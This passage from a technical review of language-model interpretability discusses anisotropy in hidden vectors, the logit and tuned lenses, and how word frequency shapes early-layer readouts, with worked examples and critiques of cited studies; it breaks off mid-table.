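Other experiments suggest that word frequency contributes to anisotropy. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* gave part of each word's training signal to words with similar grammatical roles, so that rare words received more of it. The average cosine between hidden vectors fell from 0.51 to as low as 0.31. During the second half of training, the average cosine correlated at 0.73 with the models' tendency to prefer ungrammatical sentences made of common words. However, spreading the signal evenly over all tokens, regardless of grammar,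 also lowered the average cosine, to 0.40.

### Self-attention and the counterexamples

Anisotropy also appears in models without rare tokens, which suggests that rare tokens are not its only cause. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, measured average cosines in models that read characters or bytes. All of these models had at least one clearly anisotropic layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes tended to be more anisotropic than the others. Every layer of the speech transformers they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Of the four image transformers, MiT appeared to be isotropic and ViT had a low average cosine in every layer, while the other two were clearly anisotropic in some layers. Of the five convolution-based image networks, most of which have no self-attention, only ResNet-50 was anisotropic.

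These results rule out rare word pieces as the only cause, but differences in frequency could still be the cause, because some characters and bytes are also far more common than others.

Godey and colleagues then looked for a mechanism in attention. They added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer layer. As that vector grew longer, attention became sharper, meaning that more of the weight went to a few positions. In checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and average key became aligned during training, in the same direction in some heads and in opposite directions in others. This alignment makes their dot products larger in magnitude, which helps attention become sharp. The direction of cause is uncertain. A small shared vector had little effect on the untrained layer, so training may favour sharp attention, with the drift as a result.

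They also reported that anisotropy doesn't always come from a shared mean, because in some speech models the average cosine did not track the length of the mean hidden vector across layers. This test has the same problem as the GPT-OSS comparison, which is that hidden vectors differ in length between layers, so a longer mean doesn't necessarily produce a higher cosine.

*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. It attributes this to the final normalization, which these models optimize for isotropy during training. This is at least mechanically possible, because the normalization's learned offset adds the same vector to every hidden vector and can cancel a shared mean. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer also credit Pythia's untied embeddings. But the small Pythia models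 also have untied embeddings, so untying cannot be the full explanation.

The evidence in the two papers conflicts less than their titles suggest. Self-attention may encourage anisotropy in the middle of a network without making it inevitable in the final vectors. Some of the disagreement also comes from researchers measuring different things. Kulkarni and colleagues found low average cosines among final hidden vectors, even in models whose output rows had high average cosines. An explanation for why the output rows drift, such as Adam's uneven steps, therefore doesn't necessarily explain anisotropy in the hidden vectors.

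Two recent papers suggest that the pattern forms early in training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that representations in OLMo and Pythia models collapse rapidly at the start of training. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, tracked token embeddings across checkpoints and found that common tokens stay closer to their average position than rare ones. The correlation between log frequency and distance from that position was about −0.5 in Pythia and SmolLM2 models. It was about −0.2 in one EuroBERT model and 0.1 in another. EuroBERT models train on a more balanced mix of languages and predict masked words.

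Bernas and colleagues argue that gradients then reinforce the few directions in which the hidden vectors already vary. They identified these directions early in training and compared the gradient's squared size along them with that along an equal number of perpendicular directions. At the input to OLMo-1B's last layer, the ratio was 66 early in training and 27 late. In the larger EuroBERT model, it fell from 21 to 1.6. However, the gradient for a layer's weights is a sum of products between the layer's inputs and the errors, so we should expect it to be large along the directions in which the inputs vary most. The comparison did not match the two sets of directions for variance. The results are consistent with the proposed feedback loop but do not show that it produced the anisotropy.

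### Embedding length and word frequency

Whether common tokens have shorter or longer embeddings than rare ones can depend on the optimizer. In the table above, the correlation between length and frequency was −0.66 with Adam and 0.77 with Coupled Adam, for the same architecture and data. Researchers have often reported a negative correlation, as with Adam here. Embedding length therefore can't be used as a proxy for frequency, or for how much a word matters, until someone has checked the relationship in that model.

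Short output vectors can also limit what a model can predict. *Shrink the longest* (2025) describes the "stolen probability effect", in which tokens with short embeddings can't receive high probability in any context if the embeddings mostly point in similar directions. For example, if a model has three output rows, (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), the third is the shortest and lies halfway between the other two. Its logit is therefore always the average of theirs, and its probability cannot exceed one third. Centering the rows would not help, because the third row would still lie halfway between the other two.

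### Which findings anisotropy damages

Anisotropy weakens claims based on raw cosines the most. A cosine of 0.9 between the vectors for "doctor" and "nurse" means little if random pairs from the same layer also average 0.9.

The same problem affects comparisons between layers. If random pairs average 0.3 in layer 2 and 0.9 in layer 10, a rise from 0.5 to 0.92 looks like growing similarity when it is closer to the reverse. Subtracting the average $b$ for random pairs is not enough, because the remaining range has shrunk as well. In the equal-length example, dividing by that range recovers the centered cosine:

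$$c = \frac{\cos(h_i,h_j)-b}{1-b}.$$

This gives 0.29 for layer 2 and 0.2 for layer 10.

How anisotropy affects clustering depends on its form. A uniform shared mean doesn't change the order of the cosines or the straight-line distances, so the clusters may stay the same. This may partly explain why two earlier studies, noted by Kulkarni and colleagues, found that anisotropy did not harm clustering. A dominant coordinate with high variance is more serious because it can determine the clusters under either measure.

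Anisotropy affects several other kinds of finding much less. A linear probe can absorb a shared mean into its constant, because $w\cdot(h-\mu)+b$ is the same as $w\cdot h+(b-w\cdot\mu)$. Computing a concept direction by subtracting one group's average from another's cancels the mean, although comparing several such directions raises separate questions about whitening. If a researcher intervenes on a hidden vector and the model's answer changes, the average cosine in that layer has no bearing on the result. A shared mean does affect readouts through the unembedding matrix, because it adds the same pattern of logits to every one of them.

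### What corrections can destroy

Centering removes whatever the sampled texts have in common. If they are all about winter, subtracting the mean will hide that topic, but the topic would remain if the texts covered a mix of subjects. Centered cosines from two studies are therefore comparable only if both calculated the mean from similar text.

Deleting the top components is riskier, because these directions have the most variance, and that variance may reflect more than frequency. The circle of months that Karkada and colleagues explained lies in the top two components of the month vectors, so deleting those components as a routine correction would delete the circle. Even a component that does encode frequency may help the model predict the next word.

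The model may also rely on its anisotropy. If aligned queries and keys help attention focus, as Godey and colleagues suggest, removing the shared direction inside a running model would disrupt attention. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* used training penalties to raise or lower isotropy and found that lowering it improved performance on most of the tasks and models tested. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* also questions whether making transformer representations more isotropic is useful.

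A better benchmark score also doesn't prove that a correction has uncovered meaning in the model's vectors. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (Stankevičius and Lukoševičius, 2025) applied various ways of combining and reshaping token vectors to BERT and to simple baselines. One baseline gave every token a random vector, so its sentence vectors reflected only which tokens each sentence contained. After reshaping, this baseline scored close to BERT on sentence similarity tests.

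## What the logit lens and the tuned lens measure

The logit lens shows what a language model would output if it skipped all its remaining layers. For the hidden vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, it gives token $v$ the logit

$$u_v\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

The model's real final vector also contains everything that the later layers add, so using the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero.

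A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and tested it on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, using the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow predictions, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones. After "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", the lens showed "million" at earlier layers, but the model's final prediction was a comma. The model's final top token usually ranked high by the middle layers.

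In one of the exceptions, the prompt repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers.

The readout also stopped showing the input token surprisingly early. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a readout before the first layer returns the current token. After one layer, the readout already looked more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist speculated that GPT-2 mostly works in "predictive space", turning inputs into predictions immediately and then refining them. A later addition to the post weakened this interpretation, because the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands among 50,257 tokens, so the model had not erased it. nostalgebraist also cautioned that the lens shows only some of the information in a hidden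 vector.

### Do all layers use the same coordinates?

The readout is meaningful only if an early layer represents an upcoming " sister" along the direction the unembedding matrix uses for that token, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it does.

Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for " sister" and (0, 1) for " the", and ignore the normalization. At layer 6, the hidden vector is (0, 3) whenever " sister" should come next and (−3, 0) whenever " the" should. The later layers rotate every vector a quarter turn clockwise, which produces (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the model gives the correct token a probability of 95% each time. The logit lens at layer 6 gives logits of 0 and 3 in the first case and −3 and 0 in the second, so it assigns 95% to " the" both times.

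Layer 6 separates the two cases perfectly, and a linear probe would find the difference, but the readout is the same for both. Someone who saw the readout might conclude that the layer had so far produced only a common word.

nostalgebraist used rotations as a thought experiment too, and gave two reasons why GPT-2 might avoid them. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving a vector unchanged is easy, whereas rotating it takes a specific update (here, adding (3, −3) or (3, 3)). Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Ten steps of 0.1 cost 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, while a single step of 1 costs 1. These reasons make shared coordinates likely, but a model can still depart from them if doing so lowers its loss.

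### Where the logit lens failed

The logit lens gave worse results on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) found no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even with a variant of the lens that kept the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Weight tying cannot fully explain this, because GPT-2 has tied weights and its readouts almost never resembled the input.

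The lens was also biased towards particular tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probability for each token over a large sample of text and did the same for the model's final output. They compared the two averages using the KL divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when the distributions match and grows as $q$ gives too little probability to the tokens that $p$ favours. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For a typical token in the model's output, the lens's average probability was therefore too low by a factor of roughly 16 to 32. By the same measure, the outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

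This bias is a clear vocabulary effect, since it favours the same tokens on average over all prompts. It also makes it hard to interpret a sequence of readouts as a model revising its prediction. Belrose and colleagues point out that an observer shouldn't be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move. Some of the movement from layer to layer is predictable because it is only this fixed bias fading.

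One possible source is the average shift from the later layers. If layers 10 to 32 shift every vector by about the same amount, the unembedding matrix is adapted to vectors that include this shift, but a vector read out at layer 9 does not include it.

The coordinates may also drift, so that the same direction represents different things at different layers. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how the entries of the hidden vectors vary together. In Pythia-12B, two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. However, covariance can change without drift. A layer that writes new information along a previously unused direction changes the covariance matrix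 but not what any older direction represents.

### The learned correction

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with an affine map, which multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$u_v\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

The tuned lens has a separate map for each layer, consisting of a matrix and a constant. The matrix can undo a change of coordinates, such as the quarter turn above, and the constant can replace the average of the missing updates. Training adjusts the map to minimize the average KL divergence from the model's final output to the lens's output, and leaves the model unchanged.

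Belrose and colleagues started each map at the identity, so the tuned lens was initially the same as the logit lens, and trained it for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens in total. Keeping the model's own unembedding matrix leaves far fewer parameters to train. For the smallest GPT-2, $A_\ell$ has about 590,000 entries, while a new unembedding matrix for each layer would have 38.6 million.

The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B and lower perplexity across the models tested, which had up to 20 billion parameters. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.) Maps trained on one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with little extra loss. The extra loss tended to be larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78. These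 transfer results are better evidence of drifting coordinates than covariance alone, because they show whether a map still works on another layer.

### Tests of causal relevance

A lens could predict the output well by using information that the model does not use. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output. They removed a direction by replacing the hidden vector's component along it with its average value. They then removed the same directions inside the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive overall, and removing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

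Another test checked whether a lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. The team took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia-160M, replaced the activations along them with activations from a different text, and compared the resulting changes in log probabilities. The changes agreed better in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

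These results are good evidence that the lens uses information that matters to the model's output. They are weaker evidence that the tokens it returns describe that information. Suppose a layer represents Mars, and later layers use this to produce " red". A lens that maps the Mars direction directly to " red" would pass both tests, because removing the direction makes " red" less likely in both the lens's output and the model's.

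### Skipping ahead to the answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) reports a very similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer one prompt with "red", the model first had to work out "Mars". The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens gave only fragments such as "valea" below 58% depth, but showed both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers. On two other prompts, the tuned lens returned whitespace because whitespace came next. The intermediate words sometimes appeared in the tuned lens, but ranked below tokens that fitted the coming output.

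They also ran a larger comparison on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens, and almost none in the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues chose the illustrated prompts to show this failure, and they were comparing the tuned lens with their own Jacobian lens. But the failure follows from how the tuned lens is trained. If the next token is a line break, a lens that returns a line break at every layer gets the best possible score. Barez and colleagues make the more general point that the method mainly shows what the model is likely to predict, which can hide the steps it takes to reach that prediction.

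Correlation makes the problem worse, because training the lens is a form of regression and so teaches it which outputs usually accompany a hidden vector, whether or not the vector produces them. Suppose a later attention head sometimes copies " red" from another part of the text, adding 5 to its logit, and does this in 80% of texts where the layer contains a Mars feature and 10% of texts where it doesn't. The average additions are then 4 and 0.5. A least-squares fit would attribute the difference of 3.5 to the feature, even though removing the feature would change nothing. The tuned lens minimizes KL divergence instead of squared error, but it can learn the same kind of association. The Jacobian lens would give zero in this example because it measures how the output responds to a small change in the vector.

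Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the model's final output, partly because a probe trained on correct answers may learn to solve the task itself. Matching the model's output doesn't reward the lens for going beyond what the model has learned. But because that output comes from the end of the network, a lens at layer 10 could still learn conclusions that the model reaches only at layer 30.

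### When the readout differs from the output

Still, the tuned lens does more than copy the model's final answer. Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts that contained incorrect worked examples. The lens's accuracy peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 at an early layer and fell to the level of random guessing by the last layer, so the wrong examples distorted the model's output more than the early readout.

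Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found a similar gap. They gave six language models long sequences of letters produced by hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit letters with probabilities that depend on the state. This let them calculate the true probability of each next letter. They trained a standard tuned lens on the model's own output, without showing it these probabilities. The lens's readouts from early and middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was.

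Balcells and colleagues suggest that the models form a nearly optimal prediction partway through, and that habits learned from ordinary text then make it slightly less accurate. But fitting an affine map can also average out errors. If the model's output equals the true probabilities plus errors that an affine map cannot predict from the hidden vector, the best-fitting map will tend to reproduce the true probabilities without the errors. The readout would then look better than the output even if the model had never formed that prediction at that layer. In the same study, linear probes recovered the information needed for a good prediction from the hidden vectors, which is consistent with either explanation.

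A tuned-lens readout is more informative when it differs from the model's final output than when it matches, because a difference shows that the lens has not simply copied the output. If the two match, the layer may already have computed that output, or the lens may have supplied it.

A readout can also carry information that its top tokens don't show. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a blue sphere was present. They recorded the tuned lens's scores for the two most likely answer tokens, "Yes" and "No", across the layers, and trained probes on those scores. The scores retained much of the hidden vectors' information about the image, including properties not mentioned in the question, such as an object's material. This counts against the view that training on the output removes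 everything else. However, recovering these details required the trained probes, since a person reading the lens would have seen only "Yes" or "No".

The training target seems to matter in other settings with images. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the positions where a language model receives pieces of an image. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readouts in one of four model pairs, by at most 1.8 percentage points, and lowered it in the other three. One likely reason is that predicting the next token at such a position is a poor way to find out what the piece of image shows. The training set was also fairly small, at about 1.15 million image positions.

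### Why a lower perplexity can mislead

Tuned lenses are trained to minimize the KL divergence between their output and the model's final output. A lens that copied the final output without using the layer's hidden vector would have a KL divergence of zero but provide no information about the layer. Real tuned lenses take only the hidden vector as input, but their KL divergence can still fall even if they decode that vector no more accurately.

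The bias shows how. For any readout, the average KL divergence over individual prompts is at least as large as the divergence between the averaged distributions:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D(p_x\,\|\,q_x)\right]\;\geq\; D\left(\mathbb{E}_x[p_x]\,\|\,\mathbb{E}_x[q_x]\right).$$

Here $p_x$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ and $q_x$ is the readout. A lens with a bias of 4 bits must therefore be off by at least 4 bits on average. Adding the right constant vector could remove much of that error by moving every readout towards the model's usual output, without extracting anything new from the prompt.

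Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers because of the constant $b_\ell$, a correction that is the same for every input. In these layers, the directions that the two lenses use for each token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Removing $b_\ell$ made their readouts almost identical, so the learned matrix had almost no effect.

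This is a problem for the claim that early layers differ from late ones mainly by a change of coordinates, because a large change of coordinates should have produced a matrix far from the identity. It does not rule out drift, though. Training usually starts at the identity and weight decay keeps the map near it, so the map's closeness to the identity may partly reflect the training procedure. Those layers may also contain little that any affine map could use to predict the output.

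*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used the tuned lens as the more faithful method and found that frequent tokens dominate early-layer readouts, but the lens's learned constant could produce such tokens by itself. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the logit lens more suitable than the tuned lens for choosing a layer at which to steer a model, at least in Gemma-2-2B.

There is some evidence that the tuned lens's better scores reflect more than an added constant. For each test question, Belrose and colleagues compared the layer at which Pythia-12B's top token stopped changing in the readout with the point in training at which the model's answer settled. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks, and on eight it was higher than with the logit lens. On a task about duplicate questions, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit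 lens. This suggests that the depth at which the readout settles is related to how hard the question is for the model. However, adding a constant can also change which token comes first, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tuned lens's matrix contributed.

The tuned lens can miss information as well as add it. As *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains, an attention head may write a vector that points towards the answer only after a later MLP transforms it. The MLP is nonlinear, so neither lens can fully reproduce its effect, and both may give the head a low score. To tell such a head from one that does nothing, researchers have to intervene on its output and see whether the model's answer changes.

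### What would count as a correct readout?

All these comparisons are difficult because nobody knows the true meaning of a hidden vector in the middle of a network. The tuned lens uses the final output as its standard, and the Jacobian lens uses average effects on later outputs. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) proposes a standard based on the regions into which the model itself divides the space.

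At the last layer, each token has a region of hidden vectors for which its logit is the highest. These regions form a Laguerre diagram, which assigns each point to a centre according to squared distance minus a weight. For an unembedding matrix without a bias term, the centre for token $v$ is $u_v/2$ and the weight is $\lVert u_v\rVert^2/4$. Expanding the square gives

$$\left\lVert z-\tfrac{1}{2}u_v\right\rVert^2-\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert u_v\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2-u_v\cdot z.$$

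Since $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the same for all tokens, the token with the smallest value on the left has the highest logit. Adding the same offset to every row moves the centres but not the regions, so the labels are free of one ambiguity that affects cosines.

Ma and Wolfinger's Geometric Lens labels a vector from an earlier layer by running it through the rest of the network, with each position attending only to itself. The label is the highest-scoring output token. The method needs no training.

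They tested it on prompts designed to distract the model. One describes a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names and then asks where the Louvre is. The answer is still Paris, but most models named one of the distracting cities more than 90% of the time. Ma and Wolfinger checked how often different lenses, including Patchscopes, returned the correct city at layer 20. Patchscopes inserts the hidden vector into a separate prompt and reads the model's continuation.

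| Model | Model's own answer | Logit lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0 / 1 / 0% | 5 / 15 / 0% | 55 / 25 / 13% | 56 / 31 / 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 / 15 / 19% | 7 / 52 / 16% | 9 / 39 / 27% | 25 / 61 / 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 / 3 / 2% | 32 / 1 / 24% | 41 / 3 / 29% | 41 / 6 / 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 2 / 0% | 7 / 19 / 1% | 2 / 3 / 2% | 13 / 28 / 36% |

(The three figures in each cell are for prompts whose correct answers were Paris, London and Berlin.)

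The Geometric Lens matched or beat the others in every case, sometimes by a wide margin. But Ma and Wolfinger chose layer 20 because their lens tended to return factually correct tokens around there on earlier prompts, and that choice may have favoured their lens. They left out the tuned lens because it requires training. They also did not intervene on the hidden vectors, so it is unclear whether the models used the correct city at that layer.

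Calling the label the vector's true meaning is harder to justify. The later MLPs still run, so they could turn a representation of Mars into " red" before the readout, and the Geometric Lens would then also show the result of later computation. Switching off attention also gives those layers inputs they rarely receive in normal use. Ma and Wolfinger report that for "The capital of France is", Phi-2's top label around layers 20 to 25 was "Paris" without the leading space, and that the correctly spaced " Paris" replaced it in later layers. They conclude that the model retrieves the fact first and corrects its form afterwards. The later layers may instead have needed the surrounding text to choose the spaced version, and the lens had removed their access to it.

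## Word frequency in early-layer readouts

In the first layers of a language model, the tuned lens mostly returns very common tokens such as " the". One explanation is that the model begins with a rough guess based on word frequency and then refines it. Another is that the early hidden vectors contain little that the lens can use, so the lens returns the tokens that are most likely on average. Both explanations predict similar readouts, but only the first would be a finding about the model.

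### The evidence for an early guess

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues defend the first explanation, which they call "guess-then-refine", in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* They studied GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B with ready-made tuned lenses from the method's inventors. They sorted each model's vocabulary into four groups by how often the tokens appear in English Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens made up 23–25% of the text, the next 90 made up 16–20%, the next 900 made up 16–21%, and the rest made up 35–40%. They then cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token at every layer.

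In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top-ranked predictions at the first layer, but only about a third at the final layer. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common made up about 10% of the top-ranked predictions in early layers and roughly four times that share at the end. The trend was similar in the other three models.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how often the final prediction differed from an early one. It differed from the first-layer readout about 80% of the time when that readout was one of the ten most common tokens, and nearly every time when it was outside the 100 most common.

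The 80% figure need not mean that the model revises its predictions heavily, because a lens that ignored the prompt would produce a similar one. Suppose a lens always returns " the". Its readout matches the final prediction only when that prediction is also " the". The ten most common tokens together account for only about a third of final predictions, so " the" accounts for at most that share. The final layer would therefore overturn at least about two thirds of these readouts, even though the model had made no earlier guess to revise.

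### What a lens returns without information

The tuned lens's training target, the average KL divergence from the model's output $p_x$ on each prompt $x$ to the lens's output, explains why it would favour common tokens. Suppose the lens gets no information about the prompt and must return the same distribution $q$ every time. Let $\bar p$ be the model's average output over all prompts. Since

$$\log\frac{p_x(v)}{q(v)}=\log\frac{p_x(v)}{\bar p(v)}+\log\frac{\bar p(v)}{q(v)},$$

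the average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D(p_x\,\|\,q)\right]=\mathbb{E}_x\left[D(p_x\,\|\,\bar p)\right]+D(\bar p\,\|\,q).$$

The first part doesn't depend on $q$. The second is zero when $q=\bar p$ and positive otherwise, so the best such lens returns the model's average output. For a well-trained model, this average is close to each token's frequency in text, so its top token is a very common one.

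The token with the highest average probability can even be one that the model never ranks first. Suppose three prompts are equally common, and the model gives " the" a probability of 30% after each. It gives 60% to " sister" after the first prompt, " billion" after the second and " December" after the third. On average, " the" gets 30% and the other three get 20% each. The best lens with no information about the prompt therefore returns " the" for all three.

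The tuned lens can approximate this behaviour if its learned constant is much longer than the transformed hidden vector, because the hidden vector then barely affects the result.

Real lenses do get some information. A lens's best output is the average over all prompts that this usable information doesn't distinguish. As the information increases from layer to layer, each average covers fewer prompts, and rarer tokens reach the top more often. Gupta and colleagues observed this gradual shift toward rarer tokens.

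Their own explanation uses almost the same reasoning. They write that without context, the best strategy is to choose one of the most common tokens, and they expect training to teach the model this. But a language model's training penalizes errors only in its final output, so it doesn't directly train the first layer to hold a vector that would make a good prediction if read out there. The lens, however, is trained directly to predict well from that layer.

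Networks learn this fallback quickly when it lowers the loss. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) found in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* that translation models reproduce the word frequencies of their training text early in training, whatever the context. A lens trained on a similar loss probably does the same.

### Testing the two explanations

Gupta and colleagues recognized that the lens might be responsible and ran several checks. Most of them don't separate the two explanations.

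They first compared each token's average probability in the readouts with its average in the final output. The tuned lens's averages matched those of the final output, whereas the logit lens gave common tokens too little probability in early layers. The match shows that the tuned lens doesn't inflate common tokens beyond their share of the output. However, a lens with no information about the input that always returned the average output would also match exactly.

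If common tokens have about the same average probability at the first layer as at the last, then the model does not start with more probability on them and later remove it. In the example above, " the" has an average probability of 30% in both the model's output and the readout, but it is never the top token in the output and always the top token in the readout. The headline contrast between 75% and a third comes from looking only at the top token.

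Gupta and colleagues also point out that common tokens dominate only in early layers, even though they trained the lens with the same loss at every layer. This counts against a fixed preference for common tokens. But the rival explanation predicts the same pattern, because the lens should rely most on the average where it has the least information.

In their strongest check, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the loss contribution of " the" cut by a factor of 1,000. The token makes up 4–5% of the text, and the cut made it count about as much as a much rarer token. In early layers, " the" was still the second most frequent top token.

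If the cut simply reduces the weight of that token's term in the KL divergence, we can calculate what a lens without information should do. With a weight $w_v$ on each token, its best output becomes

$$q(v)=\frac{w_v\,\bar p(v)}{\sum_u w_u\,\bar p(u)}.$$

An average probability of 4.5% for " the" would fall to about one in 21,000, far too low for the token to reach the top. The result is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation.

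However, the tuned lens can only change scores by moving the hidden vector, so it can't set each token's score separately. A move that raises the scores of " a", " of" and " and" may also raise the score of " the" if their output vectors share a direction. The nine other most common tokens had their full weight in training, so they may have kept " the" near the top. Reducing the weight of all the common tokens together would be a better test.

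Unlike the tuned lens's early readouts, the logit lens's consisted mostly of tokens outside the 1,000 most common. Gupta and colleagues reasonably reply that the logit lens decodes early layers badly and that this group contains tens of thousands of tokens. Still, the comparison shows that the common tokens appear only after the tuned lens applies its learned map. The map may translate a prediction that the model stores in other coordinates, or the constant it adds may supply the common tokens. Gurnee and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 favour the second explanation, because removing the constant made the two lenses' early readouts almost identical. Nobody has reported the same test for these four models.

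### Patching and early exit

Two further experiments concern how models use their depth more generally. Activation patching replaces a hidden vector in one run of a model with the vector from another run. Gupta and colleagues took vectors from prompts that asked whether a text was "positive" or "negative" and inserted them into runs on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. When they patched early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with one of the four letters. When they patched later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative".

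They also used the tuned lens to estimate the layer where the change should occur, by finding the first layer where all the top tokens were valid answers. The estimates matched the patching results in three models but not in Llama3-8B, where the lens ranked "neutral" highly even though it wasn't one of the options.

This experiment intervenes on the model, so the change between early and late layers can't be an artifact of the lens. It shows when the model determines the type of answer, but it doesn't show whether the first layer favours common words. Under both explanations of the early readouts, early vectors already contain little of the context.

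The early-exit experiments stop at an intermediate layer and check whether the tuned lens's top token matches the model's final prediction. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective. Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier tokens need fewer layers. But a lens that always returned " the" would also match more often on function words than on nouns. Because the experiment relies on the lens's output to determine when a prediction is complete, it can't show that the model finishes easy words early.

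Their results for multi-token facts are harder to explain by word frequency. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top of the readout at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. If the lens returned only average frequencies, we would not expect it to favour " City". By the middle layers, the readout clearly depends on the input, probably including the preceding token.

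### An early prediction from the current token

There is better evidence that models make a different kind of early prediction, called a bigram prediction, which uses only the current token. For example, " York" is likely after " New" whatever came earlier. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for the smallest set of weights that could make such predictions. They trained a mask that set most weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. In Pythia-1B, keeping just 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings produced token losses that correlated at 0.959 with those of true bigram predictions. The largest share of these weights was in the first MLP.

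They then fitted linear maps from each layer's vectors to the input embeddings and to the final hidden vectors, and measured how much rotation each map contained. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the median rotation to the input embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduced the rotation to the final hidden vectors from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. This agrees with nostalgebraist's early observation that GPT-2's readouts stop resembling the input after one layer.

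A map fitted to the final vectors can have the same problem as the tuned lens, because the map itself may supply what the layer lacks. But Chang and Bergen also removed the bigram weights from the full models, a test that requires no readout. This did about as much damage as removing a slightly larger set of weights chosen to preserve the model's normal predictions. Removing the same number of random weights had almost no effect.

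Given these results, the model likely makes an early prediction from the current token. The results don't rule out other functions for the same weights, because later layers may use the first MLP's output for many other purposes. The search also found weaker bigram subnetworks in randomly initialized models, so finding one doesn't by itself prove that training created it.

Bigram prediction could account for part of Gupta and colleagues' result, since the most likely token after many nouns is a comma or a word such as " of". Those readouts would then be real early guesses, but based on the current token rather than on overall frequency. Comparing each readout with the most common continuation of its current token would distinguish the two explanations, which grouping readouts by frequency can't do.

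When Chang and Bergen removed the bigram weights, the models' text became incoherent and repeated a single frequent token. So a common token can dominate the output even when the model lacks the weights it needs for a sensible prediction.

### The frequency offset in the final normalization

Models contain parts that adjust predictions for word frequency. One is the offset $\beta$ in GPT-2's final normalization, which contributes $u_v\cdot\beta$ to token $v$'s logit on every prompt. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) compared these contributions with word frequency, then measured the effect of removing the offset.

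| GPT-2 size | Correlation of $u_v\cdot\beta$ with frequency | Divergence from word frequencies, with / without $\beta$ | Perplexity, with / without $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
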